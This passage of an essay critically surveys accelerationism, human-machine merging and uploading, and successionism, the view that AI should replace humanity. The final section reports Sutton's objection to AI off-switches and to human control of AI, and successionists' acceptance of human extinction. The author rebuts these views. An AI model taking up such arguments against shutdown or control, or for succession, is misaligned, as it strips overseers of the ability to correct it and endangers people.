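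### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen promised humans much more. At the end of *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he lists the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, beginning with the accounts of Beff Jezos and bayeslord. He also names Land, Brand and several people from *Wired*, so the list includes both the Californian and the English predecessors.

His economic case is that everything good depends on growth, which can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth forever. He argues that markets are the best way to develop it because they draw on knowledge that no central planner could collect, and because most of the benefit goes to the public. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about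 2 per cent of the value they create.

Advocates of this view are right that sustained growth in living standards depends on technology and that the world's poor have gained enormously from it. But Nordhaus estimated an average over the whole American economy, without subtracting harms such as pollution. Such an average is little help in deciding whether to build a particular machine, especially one with unprecedented risks.

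Andreessen's argument is weaker when he says that comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". Comparative advantage is the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some work to others, because their own time is limited. It guarantees that trade is worthwhile, but it does not keep wages from falling. If AI systems are cheap to copy, their time is not very limited, and nobody will pay a person much more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. The United States had more than twenty million horses and mules around 1915 and only about three million by 1960. Horses surely still had a comparative advantage in some jobs, but that work had become worth less than their feed. Unlike horses, people can protect themselves by owning machines and voting, but those protections do not come from comparative advantage.

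Andreessen wants everyone to use as much energy as people in rich countries do, and then a thousand times more. An American uses energy at a rate of almost 10 kilowatts. A thousand times that rate for eight billion people would be nearly 80,000 terawatts, or about two-thirds as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Nearly all of it would end up as heat. If it came from nuclear fission and fusion, as Andreessen proposes, a simple calculation suggests that the Earth would have to warm by more than 30°C to radiate that heat away, even without any carbon emissions. He also writes that growth and the natural environment do not inherently conflict. That can remain true through much more growth, but not through a thousandfold increase in energy use on this planet.

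Andreessen's manifesto is best known for its list of enemies, which he says are bad ideas, not bad people. The list includes communism, bureaucracy and monopoly, but also "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". He is right that caution can be deadly. His best example is nuclear power, because fear of it led many countries to burn coal, which killed far more people. He concludes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths and that preventing the AI that would have saved those people is "a form of murder". If so, releasing an AI that kills people must be at least as bad, and somebody would have to weigh the two dangers against each other, which is the risk management he lists as an enemy.

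Andreessen denies that his philosophy is political or utopian, but Meyer (2023) argues that it is both in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. It is hard to see how an attack on socialism and regulation could avoid being political. Andreessen has a better defence against the charge of utopianism, because he expects improvement to come in small steps from imperfect people, but he also wants to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity".

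Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land, who expected nothing human to survive it, but writes that the machine "works for us" and that people will always be "the masters of technology". He offers no argument against Land's view. His evidence is that people controlled their tools in the past, but no earlier tool could make plans. He concedes that machines increasingly make decisions for people, and answers that the resulting wealth gives people more freedom overall. But people could have that kind of freedom without being able to change the machines' decisions, and then they would not be the masters of technology. Earlier in 2023, in "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen had written that people would own and control AI because it was only mathematics and code. Verdon, by contrast, expects intelligence to outgrow human bodies.

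### Buterin's defensive alternative

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered the manifesto six weeks later in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Like the accelerationists, he thinks that technology has done vastly more good than harm and that regulators delay new medicines for too long. But he argues that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead to the right direction. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to ban the chemicals that were destroying it. Solar panels became cheap partly because people worried about the climate and paid for the research.

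Buterin called his alternative d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. His central distinction is between technologies that help attackers and those that help defenders. Switzerland's mountains made it easier to defend and so helped it to stay free, and he wants inventors to produce the equivalent of mountains. His examples include:

- air filters, fast vaccines and early warning of epidemics;
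- secure software and cryptography, which let people protect their data and money without trusting a central authority;
- systems that help people to spot falsehoods, such as Community Notes on X, which displays corrections that users with opposing views both find helpful;
- local energy and communications that keep working when supply chains fail.

All these would be worth having even if AI turned out to be harmless, which makes d/acc easier to accept than a plan that depends on one forecast. The main difficulty is that many inventions help both attackers and defenders. A program that finds flaws in software, for example, can be used to repair them or to exploit them. Buterin admits that the categories blur. His examples from environmental history are also weak analogies for AI, because in each case people could see the damage and had decades to repair it, whereas they might not get a second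 chance if a superintelligence went wrong.

He takes this danger seriously, but he distrusts the usual remedy of putting a few responsible people in charge. In 2023 he ran nine small online polls that asked whether people would prefer a single group to monopolise advanced AI or everyone to wait ten years for it. A majority chose the delay every time, whichever company, government or international body he proposed, though his followers are an unusual sample. In the long term, he preferred that people enhance their own minds so that they would not become the pets of superintelligent machines.

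By January 2025, Vitalik Buterin was also proposing emergency limits on AI. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025) reports that he proposed making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm, and building a "soft pause" into industrial computing hardware that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent. The pause seems to conflict with his opposition to central power. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin tried to limit the danger of abuse by requiring the chips to get regular permission from several international bodies, which could allow either all of the chips to run or none, so nobody could shut down only their rivals. Anyone who controlled these bodies could still threaten to shut down everyone, so the scheme depends on the bodies being hard to take over.

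### Where the movements stand in 2026

E/acc began as a joke among anonymous accounts and made its public debut at a San Francisco nightclub party in November 2023, where Roose saw a banner that read "Accelerate or Die". It has no membership list, so nobody knows how many people belong to it. Some older technology enthusiasts have adopted it. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, one of them writes that it covers everything he used to discuss on the mailing lists of the Extropians, a libertarian group of transhumanists from the 1990s. People on both sides of the argument about AI read Buterin's essay, and an interview with him by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours included an advertisement for a programme for founders who want to build defensive technology.

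Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), still promotes the accelerationist case and also spends money on elections. On 1 January 2026 it reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast about the manifesto. In March its cryptocurrency arm hosted a debate between Verdon and Buterin, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), mainly about whether anyone can steer acceleration. According to a summary by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Buterin compared control of the most advanced AI by a single company or state to a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Verdon replied that open competition spreads power faster than any regulation can concentrate it. Both fear concentrated power, so they differ mostly on whether competition prevents it or lets one competitor dominate. The record of earlier industries is mixed. Personal computers put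 computing power in millions of homes, but a handful of companies came to dominate web search and social media.

The American government has also attacked effective altruists, the accelerationists' old opponents. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, November 2026) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, had accused groups tied to effective altruism of forming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" to push for tougher AI rules. A White House memo claimed that the movement cared more about shrimp than about families. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that the attention had made people curious and that the movement was growing again.

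## The view that humans should merge with machines

Transhumanists proposed that people should enhance their own minds decades before Vitalik Buterin expressed the same hope, and several people who now run or fund AI companies have taken up the idea. It is attractive because it offers everyone now alive a part in the future. But it depends on an unsolved question about what makes someone the same person over time, and on technology that so far mostly helps paralysed people type.

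### From Fedorov to Kurzweil

Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, taught that humanity's common task was to defeat death and then use science to resurrect everyone who had ever lived. The resurrected would need room, so people would have to settle other planets. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who studied in Fedorov's library as a teenager, later worked out the basic equation of rocket flight. He too wanted humanity to spread through space, but he expected advanced beings to painlessly eliminate imperfect forms of life. Historians call both men Russian cosmists.

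In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined surgeons moving an ageing person's brain out of the body and into a cylinder connected to mechanical limbs and senses. These brains could link up and share their thoughts. Bernal supposed that some people would refuse, and that the altered ones might keep them on Earth in a zoo so well run that the people inside never noticed. Émile P. Torres argues that this kind of coexistence would fail. The biologist Julian Huxley, who was also a leading eugenicist, had something milder in mind. His 1957 essay "Transhumanism" defined the term as "man remaining man, but transcending himself".

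The modern movement began in California in the late 1980s, when the British philosopher Max More co-founded the magazine *Extropy*. Its readers, the Extropians, regularly discussed mind uploading, and the magazine ran at least four articles on it between 1992 and 1994, including one by Hans Moravec. Ray Kurzweil brought these ideas to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to Fortune (2026), he predicted that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045. He kept both dates in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

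### Why merge?

Moravec (1986) wanted to merge with machines so that he would not miss what they discovered. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, he complained of the "annoying certainty" that superintelligent machines would overtake people in every field and leave them out of all the interesting developments. In *After Life*, he added that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk. He rejected less drastic options. Genetic engineers might produce cleverer people, but those people would still think with neurons, which switch fewer than a thousand times a second. Putting a brain in a robot body would give it better limbs but leave its intelligence fixed. He concluded that the mind had to leave the brain.

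Sam Altman favored merging for a different reason, safety. In *The Merge* (2017), he argued that if two species both want to be dominant, they will come into conflict. He therefore wanted people and AI to form one team whose members all care about each other, which he called "probably our best-case scenario". Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* makes the related argument that humans will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world unless they fuse with machines faster.

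Humans fight each other despite belonging to one species, so it is not obvious why a merge would bring peace. A deeper problem, which the blogger Alex Hudson (2017) pointed out, is that Altman's post assumes the machines will want to bring people with them. If they do, they are already friendly, and people don't need to merge with them to be safe. It is hard to see how people could insist on merging if the machines don't want it.

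Altman's argument works only if people merge early, while AI is still too weak to refuse. Even then, the human might soon contribute little. After computers overtook the best chess players in the late 1990s, a human and a computer working together could still beat a computer alone, but within about fifteen years chess programs were so strong that a human partner rarely added anything. A person connected to a superintelligence by an implant could end up in the same position. Uploading might avoid this, since an uploaded mind could run as fast as its hardware allowed, but only if the person survives the upload.

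### Moravec's robot surgeon

Moravec tried to show with a thought experiment that a person would survive having their brain replaced by a computer program. The patient lies awake while a robot surgeon opens the skull. The surgeon picks a clump of about a hundred neurons, maps their structure and chemistry, and writes a program that models what they do. The program runs on a computer and receives the same inputs as the neurons. Once its outputs match theirs, the surgeon fits relays around the clump and gives the patient a button that switches the program in for the neurons while it is pressed. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the new connection permanent, removes the neurons and goes on to the next clump.

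A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at one clump a second the operation would take about 27 years. In *After Life* the surgeon works faster, replacing the brain layer by layer down to the brainstem. The surgeon then lifts its hand out of the empty skull. The old body goes into spasms and dies, and the patient, who has been conscious throughout, opens a new pair of eyes.

According to this argument, the patient survives because there is no moment at which they could have died. People survive the loss of a hundred neurons all the time, and no clump seems more essential than the rest. This kind of reasoning can fail. Removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap of sand, but eventually no heap is left. Moravec's version is better because the surgeon replaces everything it removes with a working substitute. His argument therefore depends on whether the program does everything the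 neurons did, including whatever produces experience.

The button cannot settle this, because the program sends the same signals to the patient's mouth as the neurons did, so the patient will report no difference whether or not his experience has faded. The philosopher John Searle imagined in 1992 that the patient might slowly go blind while hearing his voice say that he could see. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that such a patient would be wildly wrong about his experience even though his reasoning still worked, which Chalmers found hard to believe. Chalmers's argument is a good reason to doubt Searle's story, but it doesn't rule it out.

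### The copy objection

Moravec also described a quicker method, in which a machine scans the whole brain at once and builds a new person from the scan. Suppose a woman called Anna is scanned unharmed. The copy wakes up next door, remembers Anna's childhood and is delighted with its new body. Anna is still lying on the table, and a technician proposes to kill her. She will surely object that she is about to die, and the copy's future will be little comfort to her. If the scan had destroyed her brain, she could not have objected, but it is hard to see how that would have made her any more likely to survive.

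Moravec called the view that a person is a particular piece of matter "body identity". He preferred "pattern identity", the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body. "If the process is preserved, I am preserved," he wrote. "The rest is mere jelly." He compared a person to a sentence in a book, which remains one sentence however many copies the printer makes and is lost only when the last copy is destroyed. On this view, two copies of someone would at first be one person, so killing either immediately would destroy nobody. Killing one after a year would be murder, because the two would have diverged by then. He thought people with recent backups would still fear death because of instincts that evolved when nobody had a second copy.

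The comparison with a sentence leaves out what worries Anna. A sentence has no experiences, so nothing is lost when one printed copy burns. If the technician pricks Anna's finger, she feels it and her copy doesn't, even in the first second, when their memories are still nearly identical.

Kurzweil accepts part of this objection. According to Mind Matters (2025), he suggests in his 2024 book that a copy of you probably isn't you, but that gradually replacing your neurons would preserve your identity. Mind Matters, which is hostile to his view, answers that both procedures preserve the pattern perfectly. If only one of them preserves the person, then a person must be more than a pattern. That is correct, though Kurzweil could say that a person is a pattern with an unbroken history. Human bodies already work this way, replacing their molecules throughout life.

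An unbroken history is weaker evidence that Anna survives than it seems. Suppose Moravec's surgeon keeps every clump of neurons alive and afterwards puts them back together in the old skull. There are then two Annas again, and the one with the original brain has a strong claim to be the real one. Moravec's story differs only in that the surgeon throws the neurons away. The gradual operation may seem safer mainly because nobody with the original brain is left to claim to be Anna.

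The philosopher Derek Parfit made an argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that transhumanists can use to defend replacing a person with a copy. Suppose surgeons put each half of a man's brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. He cannot be both, since they are two people. But if only one half had survived, most people would say that he had lived, and it would be odd to say that he died because both did. Parfit concluded that what matters is that someone in the future carries on a person's memories, plans and character, whether or not they are the same person. A copy does that, so on this view it is a mistake to fear being replaced by one. *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity*, a philosophical paper, takes the opposite position, that there must be a true answer about who is who, even if nobody can know it, because people are responsible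 only for what they themselves did.

Intuition is a poor guide to these cases. *Williams on the Self and the Future* (Ninan, 2021) discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's observation that people tend to think each person goes where the memories go when they imagine a body swap happening to others, but expect to stay with their own body when they imagine the same swap happening to themselves. Moravec tells his story to "you", and "you" open your eyes in the robot at the end, so the wording already assumes that the patient survived the transfer.

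The New Atlantis compares uploading to a voodoo priest's attempt to trap a soul in a doll. Moravec partly agreed, writing that pattern identity had "clear dualistic implications", meaning that it separates the mind from the matter it runs on. But the resemblance doesn't prove him wrong, because programs do move from one machine to another. No experiment could show whether people can too. Every upload would remember going in, feel fine and report that the procedure had worked, whether or not the original person had survived. A dying person might reasonably take that chance, having little to lose. If everyone alive took it and the copy objection were right, humanity would end without the uploads knowing.

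Moravec's own account of life after the transfer raises a further doubt. He expected uploaded people to speed up their thinking a thousandfold, edit out their boredom and swap memories until each remembered mostly other people's experiences. The idea of "you" would become fuzzy. Filiss's *Uploading* quotes Moravec's 1993 article for *Extropy*, which says that the resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human". A transhumanist can answer that a seventy-year-old also has little in common with the child they once were, and that nobody mourns the child. That is a fair answer if people choose each change freely. But Moravec began by asking how "you and I, personally" could take part in the future of machines, and in his account little of the original person would remain to enjoy it.

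### What technology leaders have said

Altman wrote in *The Merge* that the process had already begun, citing the control that phones, social media feeds and search engines have over what people do and when, how they feel, and what they think. He added that he had found himself "extremely addicted to the internet". In these examples machines steer people, which is nearly the opposite of the caring team he hoped for. His definition is also so broad that it is hard to test. If a close friendship with a chatbot counts as a merge, then a great many people have already merged and are still mortal.

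Altman has also put money into narrower versions of the idea. In 2018 he told MIT Technology Review that he had paid to join the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that planned to preserve brains using a procedure that kills the patient. "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud," he said. He later co-founded Merge Labs, which works on brain-computer interfaces. The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* cites an August 2025 Financial Times report that valued the company at $850 million before it had fully launched. In June 2025 he still wrote that "the merge happens slowly", as quoted by TechRadar.

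On 1 May 2026 Altman posted that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". The Nation (2026) contrasts this with his 2017 essay and argues that he doesn't expect humanity to keep its current form for long. The two statements are compatible, since Altman also preferred merging to being replaced in the 2017 essay. He didn't specify in the post how much a person could be elevated and still count as one of the people he doesn't want to replace.

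Elon Musk used the phrase "biological boot loader" before Altman did. In August 2014 he tweeted, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was increasingly probable. He presents Neuralink as a way to avoid that outcome. Musk has long argued that people exchange information with computers too slowly to keep up with AI, and that an implant would speed up the exchange. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister disputed this in "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" (2024). They estimated that human thought and action run at only about 10 bits per second, a bit being the information in one yes-or-no choice. If so, the limit is the brain's own speed, which a faster connection to a computer would not increase.

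In an interview published in June 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat said to Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist who co-founded PayPal, "I think you would prefer the human race to endure, right?" Thiel hesitated, said that he didn't know, and then said that the question had many others implicit in it. Asked directly whether the human race should survive, he said yes, "but I also would like us to radically solve these problems". *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity* (Heer, 2025) quotes the exchange as a sign that Thiel and his fellow billionaires are sick of the human species. That reads a lot into a hesitation, since Thiel's only clear answer was yes. Douthat had just asked about successor species and mergers of mind and machine, and someone who hopes, as Thiel does, that technology will defeat death could honestly wonder whether a transformed humanity would count as having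 endured.

Dario Amodei has been more cautious. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* says that uploading is "almost certainly possible in principle", but that even with powerful AI it would probably take longer than the five to ten years the essay covers. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* lists uploads among the things that might go wrong and calls the risks "disquieting" without spelling them out. Moravec's cheerful account suggests some of these risks, since anyone who can copy, edit and restart a mind for its own benefit can also do so against its will.

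Amodei's timeline is a serious problem for the case for merging. Moravec wanted to upload people so they could keep up with the machines. Amodei expects millions of AI systems, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner, to exist years before the first upload. If he is right, people would first have to live safely alongside superior machines without the help of uploading.

### Brain implants and brain emulation in 2026

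Neuralink put its first implant into a paralysed man, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024. By late January 2026 it had 21 participants in four countries, and Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) still gave that count at the end of October. A robot inserts the implant's 1,024 electrodes about four millimetres deep into the brain area that controls hand movements, according to Infostart's *Csodát tett Elon Musk agychipje a lebénult sportolónál* (2026). The implant has one electrode for every 84 million neurons in the brain, whereas Moravec's surgeon would need to reach every neuron.

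The implant detects the user's attempts to move and turns them into commands for a cursor, a keyboard or a robotic arm. Neuralink calls the product Telepathy, but The Debrief notes that it cannot read thoughts or send them to other people. According to company figures reported by Tesla Mag, several participants have matched the 8 to 10 bits per second that a healthy person transmits with a mouse, and some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes another system with which a paralysed person typed 22 words a minute and got 1.6 per cent of them wrong. These results are life-changing for people who cannot move or speak, but a healthy person would gain nothing over a mouse and keyboard.

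The closest thing to a merge with AI came in October 2026, when Neuralink's engineers spent three days at the home of a man who had lost his speech. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* reports that he could think "Hey Neuralink" followed by an instruction, and an AI agent based on xAI's Grok would carry it out on his computer. He also phoned his wife using a synthetic voice driven by his brain signals. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) cautions that these were prototypes tested on one person and that Neuralink had not published speed or accuracy figures. The agent followed the man's instructions much as it would have followed typed ones.

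Musk has forecast much faster progress than Neuralink has made. In July 2024 he expected a thousand patients by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. On 31 December 2025 he promised "high-volume production" and almost fully automated surgery during 2026, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk* reported. Instead, in November 2026 Neuralink announced that American regulators had agreed to a pivotal trial, the large study that normally comes before approval.

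Musk plans for Blindsight, an implant that would send camera images straight to the brain, to do more than restore sight. He has suggested that later versions might let people see infrared or radar, according to IBTimes UK's *'Superhuman Capabilities': Elon Musk Says Neuralink Blindsight Could One Day Restore Sight*. In March 2025 he said a human would receive one by the end of that year. On 3 December 2026 he said the first would come "soon", and *Elon Musk anunță că implantul cerebral Neuralink este aproape de lansare* (2026) notes that nobody had yet tested it on people. Landymore (2026) reports in *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* that a rival company, Science Corp, has won approval to sell an implant in Europe that sits in the eye and restores some sight to blind people without touching the brain.

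Whole-brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a particular brain that uploading would require, is much further off. Biologists published a map of the 302 neurons of a tiny worm in 1986, but nobody has used it to reproduce everything the worm does. In 2024 researchers completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, and a simple computer model based on it correctly predicted some of the fly's responses to taste. The same year, a team from Harvard and Google mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain, producing 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a map of a whole human brain would fill about 1.7 billion one-terabyte drives. The map would show mainly which neurons connect to which, while a working emulation would also have to capture how strong the connections are and how they change as the person learns.

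AI has advanced so quickly that Kurzweil's date of 2029 is a reasonable guess for human-level intelligence, but progress on joining AI to human minds gives little support to his date of 2045, unless AI itself speeds up the research. Existing methods for mapping brains also work only on dead tissue, which researchers cut into extremely thin slices. An upload made this way would be a copy of someone who had already died, without the gradual replacement that Kurzweil thinks would preserve a person's identity.

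## The view that AI should succeed humanity

Unlike people who hope to see the future by merging with machines, successionists are willing to miss it. They believe that machines that were never human could do more with the future than people can, and that people should help them take it over. Of the two best-known advocates of this view today, Richard Sutton thinks people should stop trying to control AI, while Dan Faggella thinks they should slow down until they know what kind of successor they are building.

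### Sutton's moral case

Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning. He argued for succession in two talks in 2023. In the better-known one, given in Shanghai, he drew heavily on Hans Moravec. His line about machines displacing people from existence comes from *Robot* (1999), in which Moravec advises people to give their machine "mind children" every advantage and then bow out.

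Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes the other talk, which Sutton gave at a University of Toronto conference. He called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and asked who should have the authority to set a machine's goals. He argued that people with different goals mostly manage to live together, so AI systems could also have their own goals without coming into conflict with humans. He thought it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that people might sometimes do better to regard them as citizens. He made an exception for self-driving cars.

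In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that people can choose to regard these machines as their offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or to regard them as strangers and be horrified. He found it odd that people could feel so strongly about something that was up to them.

Patel answered that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were family. This is a good reply because it accepts that AI would be family and shows that kinship alone is no reason to hand over power. Sutton also weakened his own case by suggesting that humans might be like the Neanderthals, who he said gave rise to *Homo sapiens*. Neanderthals were in fact a separate branch of the human family. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe,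 and about 2 per cent of the DNA of most people outside Africa comes from them.

*Why I am not a successionist* makes a related objection with a story about chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. However admirable the llamas are, they have replaced the chimps and are not their descendants. AI systems have a better claim to be humanity's offspring, since people make them and train them on human writing. But Sutton thinks AI should learn from its own experience, which would weaken that connection. He told Patel that the Go program AlphaZero improved on its predecessor by using no human knowledge. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn in this way. If he succeeds, humanity's successors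 may be more capable than today's AI systems but much less like the people who made them.

Sutton also compares AI to children when he objects to controlling it. In 2025 he asked the Wall Street Journal whether a parent would want a button that turns off a child who does the wrong thing, as Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Such a button would be monstrous if AI systems have experiences and interests as children do, but it is only a power switch if they have neither. Even for a conscious machine, being switched off need not be like dying, because engineers can save a program and restart it later. Parents also control their children in many ways, especially while the children are too young to be trusted.

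Patel used the comparison better. He said that parents shouldn't plan a child's whole career but are right to raise someone honest who would refuse to do harm, and that people could aim for the same with AI. Sutton asked whether any values were universal. He then accepted that people try to teach their children general principles, and proposed one himself, that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. This brings him much closer to his opponents, because many alignment researchers want little more than an honest AI that refuses to do harm, and a rule against imposed change would forbid an AI takeover.

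Sutton's views stem partly from a political worry about centralised control. In a June 2025 lecture in Singapore, reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he said that many calls for AI safety are really calls for such control. He thinks it would stifle cooperation, which he called the source of all that is good in the world. He wants to change the world around AI, rather than AI itself, so that cooperation comes naturally to AI systems. In September he told a conference in Shanghai that certain organisations and people stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

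Sutton is right that whoever controls advanced AI could abuse it, a risk that also worries Vitalik Buterin. But people cooperate partly because they need each other and because nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else. Sutton also argues that succession is inevitable, partly because power will go to the most intelligent beings. If it does, humans will eventually have little that the machines need, and much of the reason to expect cooperation will be gone.

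At the Toronto event, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas offered a different reassurance, that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Yet people wiped out the moa, the giant flightless birds of New Zealand, within about two centuries of settling there, and Steller's sea cow within 27 years of European explorers discovering it in 1741. The hunters wanted food and did not intend to exterminate either animal. People who fear AI usually have this kind of indifference in mind.

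Sutton wants people to feel proud as well as safe. He told Patel that the universe has passed through great stages, from dust to stars to planets to life, and that life is now giving rise to designed beings. Plants, animals and humans are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. Two parents can produce an intelligent child, for example, without knowing what intelligence is. Designers understand how their creations work, so they can change the design deliberately and quickly.

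By this definition, AI has not yet reached the new stage. Engineers can copy a large neural network perfectly, but they produce it by training and cannot explain most of what goes on inside it. Sutton expects researchers to eventually understand how intelligence works. Even then, people could be proud of an invention and still keep control of it, as they do with nuclear reactors.

Sutton also warned against feeling entitled to the future because humans were here first. He is open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", and he considers it rather aggressive to insist that the future go the way one wants. He thinks people should look after their own lives and families. Patel replied that a Russian who disliked the tsar in the 1900s would still have been wise to ask what kind of change was on offer. Building a successor to humanity would also settle the future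 for everyone, including people who only want to look after their families, so someone who objects to imposing a plan on the world has good reason to object to that too.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella runs Emerj, an AI research and publishing firm, and hosts *The Trajectory*, a podcast about what should come after humanity. In August 2024 he interviewed Sutton for an episode called *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. Sutton told the Singapore audience that superintelligent agents would take several decades to build. Faggella expects AGI sooner than most people do, and thinks humanity would probably fade out soon afterwards. In Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, Faggella doubts that people will have much control over this but hopes they can arrange "a nice way of bowing out".

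Faggella defines a worthy successor, in a passage Sutner quotes, as one that would surpass the whole human race in capability, intelligence, power to survive "and (subsequently) moral value". If "subsequently" means that moral value follows from capability and survival, then a paperclip maximizer that conquered the galaxy would have a great deal of it. Faggella avoids this result by adding two conditions, which Wired reported in June 2025. The successor must be conscious, and it must have "autopoiesis", a term from biology for the way a living thing continually produces itself. Faggella uses the term to mean the power to keep evolving and to create new kinds of experience.

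The second condition rules out a conscious machine that would sit in unchanging bliss forever. Faggella believes that most of what is valuable in the universe remains undiscovered, and he wants a successor that will find it. His best argument against people who would keep the world unchanged is that a human future might also miss most of this value, because human brains and senses can take in only a limited amount.

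His favourite image for consciousness is a flame. Vox reports that he suggested at his New York symposium that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is the torch that carries it for now. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't people let it? He thinks it would be a mistake to tie morality to human chromosomes for ever.

The image explains why someone who loves humanity might still want conscious machines to exist, but it does much less to explain why humans should disappear. A torch can light a second torch and keep burning, so the flame would be safer with two carriers than with one. Faggella would need to show that humans are an obstacle, perhaps because they would hold the machines back or use resources that the machines could use better. Sutton set a similar condition when he told the Wall Street Journal that human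 extinction might be acceptable if people really were keeping the universe from being the best it could be.

Meeting Faggella's two conditions would also take a lot of work before any handover. Researchers have no reliable test for consciousness in machines, and a system trained on human writing will talk about its feelings whether or not it has any. Autopoiesis may be even harder to judge in advance, because people cannot check that a machine will pursue values nobody has discovered yet, and a machine free to develop better values could develop worse ones instead.

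In a conversation with the London Futurists, he also discussed the "political singularity", the moment when the public realises that whether, and under what conditions, humanity should create an AI with godlike powers has become the most important issue. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024), he considered whether to create AGI at all.

Faggella's interest in conditions separates him from the accelerationists. According to Wired, he called the present race to AGI reckless and said his event was, if anything, for slowing AI down until it was heading in the right direction. *The Trajectory* has a series on governance, whose guests include Connor Leahy, who spoke on "slamming the brakes", and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In another episode, *A Multi-Pronged Approach to Pre-AGI Coordination*, Faggella interviewed the Chinese policy scholar Xue Lan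 about international cooperation. These choices are consistent with what he told Wired, though they don't show that he agrees with his guests.

Delay makes sense on his view, since a few decades is a very short time compared with the billions of years for which a worthy successor might flourish. But he wants governments to coordinate and also says that people won't have much control. These views are consistent only if a little control is enough to improve the outcome.

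### The two symposia

Faggella held his first "Worthy Successor" symposium in June 2025 in a San Francisco mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. Wired reported that about a hundred guests came. He had advertised it as a gathering of company founders, researchers from all the leading Western AI laboratories and important philosophers of AGI, but not all of these groups may have attended.

Three people gave talks. Ginevra Davis, a writer, argued that it might be impossible to translate human values into AI and that it would be short-sighted to try. She proposed "cosmic alignment", meaning AI that looks for deeper and more universal values than people now hold. The philosopher Michael Edward Johnson said that if value resides in consciousness, building AI without understanding consciousness is dangerous, because people might enslave something that can suffer or trust something that can't.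 He wanted both humans and machines to learn to pursue the good. Faggella spoke last and set out his two conditions.

Johnson's warning is a reason not to hurry in any direction. Davis's proposal has a gap, because a machine that announced a new universal value would have to persuade people that it had not made a mistake. They would have no way to tell a discovery from a malfunction unless they judged the claim by their present values, in which case those values would still be the final standard.

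The second symposium, which was by invitation only, took place at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Vox's reporter could attend on condition that she named only the keynote speakers when quoting people. She saw people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Faggella's talk got loud applause, and afterwards he took about two dozen guests to a hotel balcony for drinks.

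Some of the guests were transhumanists who hoped to preserve an improved version of humanity, while others wanted descendants that would leave humanity behind altogether. A biologist proposed asking AI to work out the best way to merge with people and then letting it direct its own evolution. He added that only a select group of humans would survive. A researcher from a major AI company went further and said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in them.

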